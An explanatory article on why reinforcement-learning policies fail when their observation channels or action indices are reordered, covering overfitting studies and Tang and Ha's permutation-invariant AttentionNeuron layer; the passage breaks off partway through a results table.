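# How Fixed Observation and Action Orderings Make Reinforcement-Learning Policies Brittle

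## How a trained policy comes to depend on the order of its inputs and outputs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a game, a simulated machine or a real robot. At each time step the agent receives an observation, usually a list of numbers such as sensor readings, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point, such as a fall or a time limit.

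An agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts these weights so that the agent collects more reward. The usual formal statement, given in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021), is that training seeks the weights that maximise the expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

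Whoever builds an environment must decide the order in which readings arrive and which number stands for which action. These choices make up the environment's layout, which assigns meanings to its observation channels (the positions in the agent's input) and its action indices (the numbers by which the agent names its actions). The layout is arbitrary and normally stays the same throughout training. A policy trained under one layout often fails under another, even though the machine, the goal and the available information have not changed.

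One example is CartPole, a small control task researchers have used for decades. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, part of the manual for a widely used library of test environments, lists four readings in this order: cart position, cart velocity, pole angle in radians, and pole angular velocity. Action 0 pushes left and action 1 pushes right. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

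The agent receives none of these names. The sample observation in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide is a list of four decimals, and the labels are in a code comment for the programmer. Nothing about a cart and a pole dictates the order, either. Kirsch and colleagues describe the pole angle as CartPole's usual first reading, but the manual lists it third. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, used a related cart-pole task with five readings, because the cosine and sine of the angle replace the angle.

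### How weights attach to positions

In an ordinary network, each unit of the first layer multiplies every reading by a separate weight, then adds up the products and a constant b: z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The weight w₃ multiplies whichever reading arrives third. Further layers transform these sums, and the last layer computes a score for each action index, using a separate set of weights for each. The agent then takes the action with the highest score or picks one at random with probabilities based on the scores.

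Training fits each of these weights to the input at its position. Backpropagation, the common method, changes a weight by −α·x·δ, where x is the value the weight multiplied, δ is an error signal passed back from the output, and α is the step size. In CartPole, the x for the third position is always the pole angle, so the weights there come to suit an angle's small range and its immediate importance for the next push. The rules "respond strongly to the pole angle" and "respond strongly to the third number" produce identical actions in every training episode, so they earn the same reward. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, attribute the fragility of ordinary networks to this link between weights and positions, and warn that any reordering of the inputs may be catastrophic.

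Suppose a policy consists of a single unit that multiplies CartPole's four readings by 0.1, 0.5, 10 and 2, adds the products, and pushes the cart right if the sum is positive and left otherwise. These weights are illustrative, not trained, but they sensibly give the pole's lean the most weight. Positive positions are to the right of the centre, and positive angles mean a lean to the right. If the cart is stationary at position −1 and the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right without rotating, the observation is (−1, 0, 0.05, 0) and the sum is 0.4. The policy pushes right, which brings the cart back under the pole.

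Now let position and angle change places in the list. The cart, the pole and the weights stay as they were.

| Input position | Weight | Original reading | Product | Reading after the exchange | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | −1 (cart position) | −0.1 | 0.05 (pole angle) | 0.005 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 (cart velocity) | 0 | 0 (cart velocity) | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 0.05 (pole angle) | 0.5 | −1 (cart position) | −10 |
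| Fourth | 2 | 0 (angular velocity) | 0 | 0 (angular velocity) | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.4 | | −9.995 |

The policy pushes left, away from the lean, and the pole tips further. Read as an angle, −1 would mean a lean of 57 degrees to the left, which could never have occurred in training because the episode ends at 12 degrees. The error also grows, because each push to the left moves the cart further from the centre, and the cart's position, now multiplied by 10, lowers the sum further.

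Swapping the two velocities instead does no harm at first. Both readings are zero in this state, so the sum is still 0.4, and any fault can appear only once the cart or the pole moves.

Suppose the readings are back in their original order, but the two action indices have swapped meanings, so that 0 pushes right and 1 pushes left. The sum is again 0.4 and the policy again selects action 1, but the cart now goes left. In the mirror-image state (1, 0, −0.05, 0), the sum is −0.4 and the policy selects action 0, so the cart goes right when it should go left. Swapping the actions has the same effect as reversing the sign of all four weights, so the policy reverses every correction it used to make. It therefore does worse than random pushing, which would be right about half the time.

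Making both exchanges at once yields −9.995, so the policy chooses action 0 and pushes to the right, which is correct only by accident. One good action is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle a new layout, so experiments score whole episodes.

### Four changes that experiments test

An agent whose observations are reordered, as when position and angle are swapped, may be able to work out what changed by watching the readings. For example, a velocity is the rate at which another reading changes, whatever order the readings come in. If the actions are renumbered, the readings alone give no such clue, so the agent has to try an action and see what follows. Tang and Ha cited this obstacle for outputs and limited their method to inputs. An agent would need feedback from the environment, including reward, to learn what each action does.

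Experimenters can also swap the reward semantics, meaning which objects or events bring positive reward and which bring negative. Kirsch and colleagues built a grid world, a board of squares the agent moves around, with one heart and one trap. Collecting the heart gives +1 and the trap −1, until the experimenters exchange the two values. The board looks the same after the swap, so a policy whose only input is the observation will keep heading for the heart. An agent can notice the change only if it also receives the reward as an input and can adjust its behaviour to it. Kirsch and colleagues point out that the swap is equivalent to exchanging the two image channels that show hearts and traps, so it is closely related to reordering the observation, though it shows up only in the reward.

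When the number of inputs or actions changes, an ordinary network produces no action at all, because an added input has no weights to multiply it and an added action has no output to represent it. Pedersen and Risi note that the usual remedy is to train a new network whenever someone adds a sensor.

### Invariance and equivariance

Tang and Ha define two mathematical properties of functions for which order is irrelevant. Let x be a list of n numbers, and let x[s] be the same list reordered by a permutation s. A function f is permutation-invariant if f(x[s]) = f(x) for every list and every permutation. The average is an example. The readings (−1, 0, 0.05, 0) and (0.05, 0, −1, 0) both have an average of −0.2375.

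A function h is permutation-equivariant if reordering its input reorders its output in the same way, so that h(x[s]) = h(x)[s] for every reordering s. For example, a controller for a robot with three motorised joints might give each joint a torque of −2 times its deviation from rest. Deviations of (0.3, −0.1, 0) then produce torques of (−0.6, 0.2, 0). Listing the joints in reverse order changes the deviations to (0, −0.1, 0.3) and the torques to (0, 0.2, −0.6), so each joint still gets the same torque.

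Invariance is the right property when the sensors may change order but the actions keep their meaning. Equivariance suits cases where each output belongs to a particular input, as with joints and their motors or the members of a team. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) applies equivariance to one policy that controls several agents. Reordering the agents in the input must reorder their action scores in the same way. Renumbering CartPole's actions fits neither definition neatly, because its four inputs and two outputs can be reordered independently.

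A fully connected network has neither property unless its weights take special values. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a transformer, a network whose parts exchange information through learned attention, with an ordinary multilayer network in agents that observe a scene as a set of objects. The transformer is permutation-invariant because it averages over the objects at the end. The multilayer network is not, so it fails when the objects arrive shuffled.

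Invariance alone doesn't make a policy useful, since a policy that always pushes left is perfectly invariant. Invariance also discards information about which reading is which. In the state (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), the cart is slightly to the right and the pole leans left; in (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0), both are reversed. The example policy computes −0.99 for the first state and pushes left, and computes 0.99 for the second and pushes right. Because the two lists hold the same four numbers, an invariant function of the current readings alone must choose the same push for both, which is wrong for one of them. Past readings and past actions can reveal which number is which, and Tang and Ha's agents use both. Memory is not always necessary, however. Pedersen and Risi found invariant networks without memory that kept CartPole's pole up for nearly the full 500 steps on average, presumably because good control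 seldom lets such confusable states arise.

### Why a new layout is not a harder task

If a trained policy scores worse after a researcher makes CartPole's pole heavier, the policy may have over-specialised by learning something that works only under the training conditions. Or the task may have become harder, in which case a policy trained on the heavy pole might score worse too.

Reordering rules out the second explanation. After position and angle swap places, a policy with weights (10, 0.5, 0.1, 2) computes the same sums as the old policy did before the swap. In the state above, it gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and pushes right. If the action indices swap places, reversing the sign of every weight restores the old behaviour.

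Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, prove the general result. Their setting is a decision process with states s, actions a and a probability p(s̃, r | s, a) of moving to state s̃ with reward r. A relabelling consists of a one-to-one map f from old states to new ones and, for each state, a one-to-one map g_s from old actions to new ones, such that

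p(s̃, r | s, a) = p′(f(s̃), r | f(s), g_s(a)).

The renamed process p′ gives every renamed move the same probability and reward that the move had before. Relabelling leaves the structure of the process unchanged, so the optimal policies of the two processes correspond one to one.

This applies to the best possible policy, which training might not find. But Kirsch and colleagues show that training by backpropagation does not depend on order either, for fully connected networks with randomly drawn starting weights. An agent trained from scratch on the new layout should therefore do as well as the old agent did on the old one, apart from chance differences. Convolutional networks are an exception because they process neighbouring pixels together. Shuffling an image's pixels breaks up the neighbourhoods these networks rely on, so even a newly trained one may do worse.

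The argument applies to the heart-and-trap swap, which is a relabelling, but not to a change in the number of channels or actions. An extra channel of noise gives a fresh agent more to sort out, and a missing sensor may take away something it needs. Even for pure reorderings, a fresh agent has a whole training run to learn one layout, whereas a trained agent with frozen weights has to work out an unfamiliar layout while it is acting, with the pole already starting to fall. A low score in that case shows that the trained agent did not cope with the change, but not whether it has lost its skill at the original task.

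Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, separated these possibilities on simulated walking robots. Their policies use MetaMorph, a design in which one network controls many bodies and reads a description of each. The description records physical facts, such as masses and lengths, but also conventions with no physical content: the order of the joints, the direction of rotation that counts as positive, and the pose that counts as zero. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of 80 robots from the training set under other conventions, checked numerically that the physics had not changed, and ran three trained policies without changing their weights.

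Changing the input and output conventions for known robots cut the policies' mean return, the total reward per episode, from 4030.6 to 51.6. The mean return on 98 robots whose bodies were new to the policies was 1489.6, so describing a known robot in an unfamiliar way reduced performance more than switching to a new robot. When the experimenters converted the inputs and outputs back to the original conventions, the same weights reproduced the original return exactly in all 2,400 cases, so the policies had not lost the ability to walk.

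Order contributed less to that collapse than the direction convention for joints. Reordering links and joints by itself left 35.8% of the return, about the same loss as switching to a new robot. Reversing the positive direction of joints, which flips the sign of their readings and commands, left only 3.6%, and moving the zero pose left 97.7%. Malladi and colleagues do not find this surprising, since an unconstrained policy would not generally be expected to handle a convention absent from its training. They criticize evaluations that change the robot, keep the conventions fixed, and take a good score as evidence that the policy has learned something about robots.

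### Where layouts change in practice

Engineers meet this problem when they move a policy between simulators. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* gives the example of a robot with five joints. The older program, Isaac Gym, follows one branch of the body to its end before starting the next and lists the joints as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its successor, Isaac Sim, works outwards level by level and lists them as 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. To keep using an old policy, a user must convert the readings to the old order before they reach the network and convert the network's commands to the new order. Both programs also store a rotation as four numbers, but one places the component called w last and the other places it first. The same difficulty persists between newer physics engines, and NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* guide names it as the main challenge in moving a policy from one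 to another.

A controller that serves several machines faces a similar risk, since different engineers may have written the machines' descriptions using different conventions.

Wiring errors can also change the order of inputs or outputs. Tang and Ha suggest that policies indifferent to input order could avoid errors from cross-wired sensors in real robots. The best-known accident of this type involved the outputs of a rocket with no learned policy on board. Europe's Vega launcher lost control during flight VV17 in November 2020. According to SpaceNews, the cables to two of the actuators that steer the upper stage were swapped, so commands intended for one went to the other. ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17 Independent Enquiry Commission announces conclusions* reports that the official enquiry blamed incorrect routing and connection of the control lines, which inverted the steering commands,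 and found no fault with the qualification of the design.

If an engineer knows the new order, as in the simulator case, a short conversion step solves the problem, and the network doesn't need to tolerate reordering. That tolerance is useful when nobody knows the order has changed, as before the Vega launch, or when the order changes during operation. It is unclear how often learned controllers meet these conditions. Malladi and colleagues measured how much harm a changed convention does but did not estimate how common such changes are in deployed robots.

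## Overfitting in reinforcement learning as understood before 2021

Researchers knew that reinforcement-learning agents could overfit, or over-specialise to their training conditions, years before anyone systematically shuffled observation channels. Some agents memorised sequences of actions, some memorised mazes, and others relied on irrelevant parts of the screen.

### Replaying a deterministic game

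The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that its early versions were deterministic. A game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always led to the same result. A program could therefore reach a high score by finding one good sequence and repeating it, without using the images on the screen.

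An algorithm called the Brute deliberately memorizes sequences of actions. It stores the histories it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to search for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues responded with sticky actions. At every step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability ς, which they set to 0.25, and otherwise executes the newly chosen one. A memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game, whereas a policy that chooses actions based on the screen can adjust. They compared the Brute with DQN, a method that trains a neural network to predict the return from each action. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

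| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Each algorithm trained separately under each condition, so the table shows that the Brute cannot learn in a random game, but not how well a sequence it had already learned in a deterministic game would score once randomness was added. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, made sticky actions the default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores there, but Rainbow, a successor to DQN, still outscored DQN.

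Sticky actions change the timing of commands but not their numbering, so an action index that means "left" in training still means "left" in the test.

### Memorising mazes

Sticky actions missed another kind of memorisation. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on grid mazes containing five objects. Two were worth +1 each, two were worth −1 each, and the fifth, a key, was worth 0.1 and ended the episode. The best possible total was therefore 2.1. An agent that failed to reach the key within 200 steps lost 1.

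The researchers trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes and tested them on others. In the simplest version, an empty room of 9 by 9 squares, the best convolutional agents averaged the maximum score of 2.1 on their training mazes, regardless of how many there were. Their average on new mazes rose with the number of training mazes, from −0.1 after training on 10 to 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

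Fully connected networks also reached 2.1 in training but did worse on new mazes at every training size, with averages from −0.6 to 1.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to convolutional networks reusing weights across the whole board. A bomb is equally bad in any square, and a network that shares weights between squares does not have to learn this separately for each one.

To test how much an agent could memorise, the researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability 0.5. The flips were fixed for each maze, so an agent could score well only by recognising the maze and remembering which objects were good in it. Convolutional agents averaged at least 2.0 on up to 1,000 such mazes and 1.2 on 10,000, but their averages on new mazes were all negative. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied randomised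 rewards to continuous control tasks and also found agents that memorised their training set perfectly and failed on the test set.

Memorising boards would not help with the heart-and-trap swap, in which the same board can carry either assignment of rewards.

When Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions to the training mazes, overfitted agents kept their high scores. One agent had learned only ten mazes, and when a repeated action pushed it off its route, it stepped back and carried on. The researchers describe its knowledge as a "soft" lookup table that tolerates small disturbances. Starting the same agent at a different point in a familiar maze exposed its overfitting, as it collected nothing for the whole episode. But random starts did not expose agents that had memorised many mazes with random rewards, because these agents had also learned to navigate. The researchers recommend testing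 on separate mazes even when the environment is random.

Training on more mazes does not always close the gap between training and test performance. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still found a sizeable gap after training an agent on 20,000 mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, in which the agent saw only the 9 by 9 patch around it.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the walls, each object and the agent's location each had a separate image channel, and the five actions were up, down, left, right and stay. These assignments were the same in every maze, so an agent could score 2.1 on new mazes and still depend completely on the order of its channels. Zhang and colleagues mention a change of control convention only as an analogy. They describe a bicycle whose front wheel turns right when the rider turns the handlebars left, which can take a person several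 months to relearn to ride.

### Irrelevant readings that predict reward

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the question of layout by changing only what the agent sees. It began with the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, in which an agent earns reward for moving right. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner and background objects such as clouds, all of which change as the character advances.

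An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the mean reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains were modest, so the scoreboard accounted for only a small part of the agents' poor performance on new levels.

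For a cleaner test, they fixed a single decision process with states s, actions, rewards and dynamics. Each level θ adds only an observation function

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f(s) is the part of the observation that depends on the state in the same way in every level, and g_θ(s) is a part that changes from level to level. The function h combines them, in most of the experiments by concatenating them. Both parts carry information about the state, so within one level either may predict the right action. The generalisation gap is the average reward on the training levels minus the expected reward over all levels. A policy that ignores g_θ earns the same reward in every level, so it has no gap.

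A made-up example with one state variable, s, shows why training does not find that policy by itself. Suppose the correct action is −2s and the policy receives two readings. The first, x₁, is always s, while the second, x₂, is s in the training level and −s in some other level. A policy that computes k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ is perfect in training whenever k₁ + k₂ = −2. Because the two readings are identical in training, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. If they start at zero, they both end at −1. In the other level, these weights produce −s + s = 0, whereas the weights (−2, 0) would produce the correct action in both levels.

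Song and colleagues prove a general version for a one-step control problem with n state variables and p varying channels. Their proof implies that after training on m levels from zero weights, the constant channels supply m/(m + 1) of the correct response and the varying channels supply the rest. The expected cost on new levels simplifies to

n(1 + nm/p) / (2(m + 1)²),

where the best possible cost is zero. With n = 10 and p = 1,000, a policy that does nothing costs 5, a policy trained on one level costs about 1.26, and one trained on nine levels costs about 0.05. Random starting weights add a further error, because gradient descent never changes some of their components.

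In the many-step version of this problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of varying channels. Using more or wider linear layers reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can't compute anything that a single layer can't. The researchers conclude that the extra layers steer training towards simpler policies.

They also tried standard control tasks, including CartPole. They converted each task's readings into 30 constant channels and 100 varying ones, and trained agents on ten levels. Test performance improved noticeably during training on CartPole and a simulated swimmer, but not on other tasks. Larger networks often generalised better, though this depended on the task and the activation function.

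A further experiment hid the constant part of the observation and showed only g_θ(s), as an image, so a policy could succeed only by memorising each level. On a linear control problem, the smallest of three convolutional networks could memorise 30 levels but not 50, the next could memorise 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise even 2. In CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, the largest of these networks generalised best and the smallest worst. The researchers also trained sixteen other networks on 100 CoinRun levels, and all scored 9 or 10 in training but only 2.5 to 6.5 in testing.

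In the main benchmark, the channels that matter stay in the same positions in every level. The ideal policy gives them useful weights and gives the varying channels zero weight, so swapping a constant channel with a varying one would disable it. Song and colleagues point out that penalising the first-layer weights on the varying channels trivially solves the problem, but this works only because those channels never change position. The memorisation test changes what every position means from level to level, and the researchers considered generalisation impossible there because no network could undo every level's mixing at once. That reasoning applies to a policy without memory, but an agent that remembers what it has seen and done might work out the mixing as it goes.

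### Networks indifferent to the order of agents

Researchers who train several agents together had already begun using order-independent networks, for a different reason. Many of their methods use a central critic, a network that estimates the expected return from all the agents' observations and actions. The critic guides the training of each agent's policy. Its input must list the agents in some order, and four identical agents can be listed in 24 ways. Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019), in *PIC*, argue that an ordinary critic wastes experience learning that all 24 lists describe the same situation.

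Their permutation-invariant critic represents each agent i by a row of numbers h_i, which at first holds its observation and action. Each layer computes a new row for every agent:

h_i′ = σ(h_i W_self + (1/N) Σ_{j≠i} h_j W_other),

where N is the number of agents and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Because all agents share the two weight matrices, each layer is permutation-equivariant. The critic then takes the largest value in each column, which removes the order altogether. Sharing weights also keeps the network small. With 100 agents, this critic has 46,000 weights and the ordinary one has 413,000.

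Liu and colleagues report rewards about 15% to 50% higher than with an ordinary critic, though some individual results fall outside that range. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the average reward rose from −3,943 to −3,383 with six agents and from −6,490 to −1,999 with fifteen. With three agents the difference was not statistically significant, and in one eight-agent task the two critics had identical scores. Shuffling the agents during training, a simpler alternative, helped the ordinary critic little and sometimes made it worse.

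The critic's estimate is unchanged only when whole agents are swapped. Within each row, the agent's location, velocity and five action values have fixed positions, each with its own weights in W_self and W_other, so swapping location and velocity in every row would generally change the estimate. The policies that choose the actions remained ordinary networks.

Permutation invariance is also a safe assumption when agents are interchangeable. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if reordering the agents leaves the rewards and dynamics unchanged, the optimal value function is permutation-invariant, so a permutation-invariant critic can represent it. The proof does not cover CartPole's position and angle, because they are not interchangeable.

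### The older findings in 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that agents still memorise their training environments. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that drone-racing policies trained on a single track effectively learn one trajectory. One drone turned right on an unfamiliar track and crashed because the first turn on its training track had gone right. A generalist policy succeeded in 69.8% of tests when it received the drone's state directly and in 60.8% when it relied on vision, but it flew about 15% slower than the single-track specialists. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a standard algorithm kept improving in its one training environment while its rewards in unseen ones stayed low.

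The usual response to overfitting is still to vary the scenarios. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of overfitting to map layouts, traffic patterns and simulator bugs, and advises drawing the training, validation and test scenarios from different distributions. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) train agents to find security weaknesses in simulated computer networks, and generate a new network of five to eight machines for every episode. Unlike the older tests, their simulator also rebuilds the list of available actions for each episode, but it always describes each machine in the same format.

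Changes in appearance also remain a problem. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same formal set-up as Song and colleagues, in which the dynamics and rewards are fixed and the observation function varies. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues examined the signals that an agent's image-processing layers pass to the layers that choose actions. New backgrounds mostly shifted these signals along directions in which they already varied during training, and ten such directions accounted for 87.5% of the shift in their average.

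Adding random noise along those directions during training raised the peak return by up to 20% in the researchers' own platform game. It also beat the unmodified baseline in all five games they tried from Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, though another method was clearly best in one of them. The advantage shrank when they inverted the colours, replacing each pixel value c with 255 − c. Inversion loses no information and leaves the game just as hard, but it changes what every input number means. Reversing the joint directions, which greatly worsened the walking robots' performance, is a similar change.

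## Shuffling the sensors of trained controllers, 2021

The overfitting studies of 2017 to 2019 gave agents new mazes, repeated actions and misleading extra readings, but usually kept the readings an agent needed in the same positions. Tang and Ha trained controllers in the usual way, then shuffled the sensor readings at test time. They also built a network layer whose output does not depend on the order of the readings.

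### How far ordinary networks fell

Their smaller task was cart-pole swing-up, in which the pole may start far from upright and the agent must swing it up and then balance it. The agent receives five readings, CartPole's four with the angle replaced by its cosine and sine, and outputs one number, the force on the cart. The reward at each step increases as the cart gets closer to the centre and the pole gets closer to upright. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, point out that no linear policy can solve this task, because the controller has to add energy to the pole and then remove it near the top.

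The larger task was the PyBullet Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. Its 28 readings describe the body, the joints and the feet's contact with the ground. The agent earns reward by moving in a straight line as fast as possible.

An ordinary two-layer network averaged a score of 593 on cart-pole swing-up with its sensor readings in their usual order and 38 when they were shuffled. On the Ant task, the average fell from 2,700 to 232.

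The cart-pole scores vary greatly between test episodes, with standard deviations of 433 for the ordered readings and 120 for the shuffled ones. Tang and Ha chose a version of the task that draws starting positions and velocities from a broad range, which widens the spread. In *EvoJAX*, Tang, Tian and Ha (2022) offer a narrow and a broad range for the same task and call the broad one much harder.

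Tang and Ha's network probably succeeded from most starting states and failed from the others. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. If a step earns at most one point, a controller that scores 950 in 60% of episodes and 60 in the rest has a mean of 594 and a standard deviation of 436, which is almost what Tang and Ha measured. This explanation also fits Freeman and colleagues' rough scale for the swing-up task, in which an agent scoring above about 500 balances the pole most of the time, and one scoring below about 300 typically spins the pole or drives off the screen.

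The mean of 593 over 1,000 test episodes is uncertain by only about 14 points, so unlucky starts cannot explain the fall to 38. The Ant's scores vary much less, with a standard deviation of 28 before shuffling.

### An order-independent first layer

Tang and Ha considered training on shuffled inputs, but an ordinary network would need enough capacity to memorise every order it might receive. Five readings have 120 possible orders, and 28 have about 3 × 10²⁹. They wanted a network whose output is exactly the same for every input order, even if it trains on only one.

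Their AttentionNeuron layer takes the place of the policy network's first layer. At each time step it works as follows.

1. Each reading goes into its own copy of a small network module. All the copies have the same weights, so no weight belongs to a position.
2. From its reading and the agent's previous action, each module computes a key, a short list of numbers that characterises the channel. It also passes on a value, which in the two control tasks is simply the reading.
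3. The layer compares every key with a fixed set of queries, which are lists of numbers that do not depend on the observation. Each comparison produces a weight. Cart-pole has 16 queries and the Ant has 32.
4. For each query, the layer multiplies every value by its weight and adds up the products. These sums form the latent code, which the rest of the policy turns into an action.

In matrix form, the latent code at time t is

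m_t = σ( (Q W_q)(K W_k)ᵀ / √d_q ) (V W_v).

K and V hold the keys and values, with one row per input, and Q holds the queries. W_q, W_k and W_v are weight matrices, and dividing by √d_q keeps the products moderate. In the control tasks, W_v leaves V unchanged and σ is tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. In the image tasks, σ is softmax, which turns the weights for each query into positive numbers that sum to 1.

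For one query in a control task, the formula reduces to

m_j = Σ_i tanh(q_j·k_i / √d_q) o[i],

where o[i] is the i-th reading and q_j and k_i are the query and key after multiplication by their matrices. Unlike an ordinary unit, AttentionNeuron recomputes each weight at every step from the channel's own signal, so the weight moves with the reading.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Three inputs have the readings 0.3, −1 and 2, and their modules produce the single-number keys 1, −0.5 and 0.2. The queries are 1 and 2, and the scaling factor is 1.

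| Input | Reading | Key | Weight for query 1 | Product | Weight for query 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.228 | 0.964 | 0.289 |
| B | −1 | −0.5 | −0.462 | 0.462 | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.395 | 0.380 | 0.760 |
| Sum | | | | 1.085 | | 1.811 |

If the inputs arrive in the order C, A, B, each reading still produces the same key and weights. The products for the first query become 0.395, 0.228 and 0.462, which again add up to 1.085, and the second sum stays at 1.811. Softmax preserves this independence from order, because it only divides each query's weights by a total that is the same in any order.

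For the layer to be invariant, its queries must not depend on the input. In ordinary self-attention they are computed from the observation, which makes the layer equivariant rather than invariant. Tang and Ha drew on the Set Transformer, an earlier network for unordered sets that replaced these queries with learned ones, but fixed the queries, Q, in advance. They set Q to the numerical codes that transformers use to mark positions, because this encouraged the layer to produce distinct outputs for different queries. The latent code therefore has a stable order, so ordinary layers with position-specific weights can take it as input. Pedersen and Risi later achieved this with simple averaging instead of attention.

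### Identifying a channel from its history

The module receives no label with its reading, so a value of 0.3 could be the cart's position or the sine of the pole's angle. Tang and Ha therefore used an LSTM, a network that updates a memory at every step, to compute the keys in the control tasks. A position and a velocity tend to change differently over several steps, and the memory can capture the difference.

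Memory alone may not be enough for a module to identify its sensor on a legged robot, because most of the Ant's readings are joint angles and velocities that have the same numerical range and change in similar ways. Each module can also use the previous action. If a reading tends to rise after a positive command to one joint, it probably belongs to that joint.

*Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ha and Tang, 2021), a short account for a general audience, describes each module as inferring its signal's meaning by attending to what the other modules receive. In the formula, however, a module's key depends only on its own readings and on past actions, so the other modules' readings can influence the key only through the actions they helped to produce. At the first step of an episode, when all the memories are blank, the layer can't distinguish two channels with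 the same reading.

During an episode, each memory stays with its channel. Shuffling the readings before the episode starts therefore doesn't change the latent code, and Tang and Ha confirmed this by running the same cart-pole episode with the readings in two orders. Their agent scored 472 with ordered readings and 471 with shuffled ones. The near-equal scores follow from the design, but the experiment was needed to find out whether a network restricted in this way could control the pole at all.

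They also used linear regression to reconstruct each reading from the latent code, to see how much of the observation it retains. R², the share of a reading's variation that the regression accounts for, was 0.63 for the cosine of the angle, 0.62 for the cart's velocity, 0.55 for the angular velocity and 0.35 for the cart's position. It was lowest, at 0.23, for the sine, which distinguishes a lean to the left from a lean to the right. However, linear regression can miss information that the code holds in another form.

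### What invariance cost

The invariant agent scored 472 on ordered readings, 121 points less than the ordinary network's 593. The gap is about six times its standard error over 1,000 episodes. Tang and Ha attribute the gap to the time each module needs at the start of an episode to interpret its signal. This is plausible because the cart may start with a high velocity, and a controller that identifies its sensors too late may already have lost control.

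They did not test this explanation, and the standard deviations cover different episodes rather than separately trained networks. Some of the gap may come from training. Modified versions of the layer reached 512 in 2025 and 538 in 2026, even though both still had to identify their inputs. On the Ant, the invariant agent scored 2,576 with shuffled readings, only 5% below the ordinary network's score with ordered ones.

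Training took a lot of computation. Tang and Ha used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tests many random variations of a network's weights and moves towards those that score best. They tested 256 variations per generation, each for 16 episodes. Cart-pole took 14,000 generations, or about 57 million episodes, and three days on 256 processors. The Ant took 12,000 generations and five days. Tang and Ha did not tune these settings for efficiency, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the computation is due to invariance. Training time also depends on software. EvoJAX cut it from 37 minutes to 2 for a hard swing-up controller.

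### Reshuffling during an episode

The invariance is exact only if the order stays fixed throughout an episode. After a reshuffle halfway through, a module that had been receiving the cart's position may receive the pole's angular velocity, while its memory still reflects the old signal. Its keys will be unreliable until new readings have replaced that memory.

Tang and Ha reshuffled the readings at regular intervals without training the agents for it. The table also includes two image-based games. In Atari Pong, a table-tennis game, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. In CarRacing, the agent sees a track from above and controls steering, acceleration and braking.

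| Reshuffle interval | Cart-pole swing-up | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
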